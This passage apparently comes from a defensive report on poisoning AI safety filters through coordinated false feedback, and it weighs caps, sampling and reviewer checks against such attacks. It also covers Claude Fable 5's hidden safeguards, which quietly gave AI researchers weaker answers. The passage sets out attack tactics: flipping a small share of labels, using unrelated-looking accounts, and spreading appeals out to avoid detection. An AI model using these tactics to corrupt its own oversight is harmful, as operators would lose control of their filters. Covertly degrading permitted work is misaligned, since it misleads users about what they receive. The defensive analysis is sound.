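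The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 votes, half of them malicious, false claims appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code spread more easily, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions after training on 2,000 votes, a tenth of them malicious. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to train a model to favor something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

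Other studies reach similar results but assume more capable attackers. *SAFER* (2025) examines reward models, which score answers during a language model's training. Flipping 0.5% to 5% of the training labels made such a model much worse at scoring safety but barely changed how it scored ordinary chat. Choosing which labels to flip required access to the model's internals. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning 1% of the training examples could make a rapidly retrained safety filter block chosen kinds of harmless request or miss harmful ones.

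A risk score with a few weights should be harder to poison than a large model. All the reviews for one type of risk affect the same few weights, so honest labels counteract false ones, and the share of false labels matters more than their number. A large model can learn a narrow exception from a hundred examples while its other decisions barely change. Operators therefore have more reason to keep unchecked feedback out of the training data for a large detector model than out of the data used to retune the weights. The weights for rare risks are easier to poison, because there are so few honest labels that even a handful of false ones is a large share.

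### Limiting the influence of false appeals

Suppose the operator receives 220 honest appeals against wrong blocks and 100 false ones from a coordinated group. If every appeal counts as a confirmed false positive, the false ones supply 31% of the evidence. The operator could instead count at most five appeals from any group of linked accounts, such as those that share a payment card or network address.

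| | False appeals counted | Honest appeals counted | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 220 | 31% |
| Cap of 5, attackers in one linked group | 5 | 220 | 2% |
| Cap of 5, attackers in 20 groups that look unrelated | 100 | 220 | 31% |
| Cap of 5, attackers in one group, and 40 honest appeals from one hospital's network | 5 | 185 | 3% |

The cap depends on how well the operator can link accounts, and attackers can buy accounts that look unrelated. It also discards appeals from honest users. In the last row, the hospital's staff may all have run into the same fault in the filter, but only five of their 40 appeals count.

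The overall share of false appeals can hide an attack concentrated on one type of risk. If all 100 false appeals concern weapons and only five honest ones do, the false appeals make up 95% of the evidence for the weapons profile without the cap and 50% with it. The operator should check the shares for each type of risk separately, and severe risks need stronger protection than a cap.

**Random sampling.** The strongest protection is to fit the weights only to random samples of the log, since users can't choose which requests the reviewers read. In the running example, an attacker would have to send about 10,000 requests a day to supply 1% of a random sample of all traffic. Blocked requests are easier to flood because there are only 3,000 of them, and another 300 would make up 9% of the total. The operator should therefore also limit how much each linked group counts in the fit. Sampling is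 slow to pick up rare problems that honest users could have reported at once. If reviewers read a tenth of all blocked requests, a wrong block that happens once a week will enter the sample about once every ten weeks.

**Reviewer confirmation.** Reviewers can read the appeals and count only those they agree with. If they wrongly accept one false appeal in 20, five of the 100 false appeals get through, as many as with the cap. At three minutes each, 320 appeals take 16 hours a day to review, and honest users have to wait for a decision. Ming describes a similar human check at Sangfor. Automated checks for consistent reports, like the one in *LiSA*, protect less well because coordinated false reports agree with one another. Confirmation is not enough by itself, since the attack messages in the SpamBayes experiments had correct labels.

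Waiting a week before using new feedback gives the operator time to notice a burst of appeals, but it also leaves known errors in place. Delaying the new weights from the earlier replay by a week would add 2,380 wrong blocks and 280 misses. An attacker can also avoid a burst by spreading the appeals over several months.

Limiting how far the weights can move contains the damage from attacks that nobody notices. With the earlier total limit of 0.5 in log-odds, a successful attack can raise an effective threshold from 2% to at most about 3.3%. But the limit applies equally to honest corrections. If a group of nurses needs a change of 2.0, the filter will make only a quarter of it until someone approves the rest.

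Bursztein also recommends comparing the new filter with the old one and testing it on a fixed set of examples before release. The narrow attack on SpamBayes showed that a fixed set can't reveal damage to a topic it doesn't include, so the set should contain harmless requests on subjects that someone might want the filter to block.

### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Users can appeal only if they know the filter has acted, but visible decisions also make the filter easier to probe. Anthropic changed its mind about this trade-off within days of releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model had hidden safeguards against requests for help developing frontier language models. According to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), these safeguards reduced the model's abilities for people working on tasks such as training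 pipelines or chip designs. The system card disclosed the policy, but users got no notice when it affected their requests. SemiAnalysis and other critics called the policy "secret sabotage".

Anthropic apologised on 11 June and said it would make these safeguards visible. Flagged requests would openly go to the weaker model Opus 4.8, as they already did in cybersecurity and biology, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguards at first. Anthropic said that users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Hidden safeguards can have a narrower target, which had allowed the company to release quickly with very few false positives.

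The explanation implies that visible safeguards will wrongly flag more harmless requests, though Anthropic gave no rates for either version. This fits the theory of strategic classification. If users can find the edge of what the filter blocks, some will change their requests to fall just outside it, so the filter needs a safety margin like the one for cybersecurity.

The case against hiding the safeguards is also strong. A researcher whose harmless request triggers a hidden safeguard gets a worse answer and may think it is the best the model can do. The researcher might then draw a wrong conclusion from it, and has no reason to appeal. Nobody outside the company can check that false positives are rare, and the company loses users' help in finding them. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. He objects to the policy, so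 even a filter that made no mistakes would not resolve his objection.

Hardt and colleagues warned that secrecy is not a robust defence, because information gets out and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. The safeguards in Fable 5 didn't stay hidden for long. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers noticed the model quietly sending certain requests to a lesser model.

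An operator can be open about the decision without revealing how the filter reached it. The user would learn that the filter blocked the request, for which type of risk, and how to appeal. The score, the factors and the threshold would stay in the log for reviewers. Someone probing the filter would still learn from each attempt whether the filter blocked it, so the operator would also need to limit retries. Honest users could appeal, but they would not know which words had caused the block.
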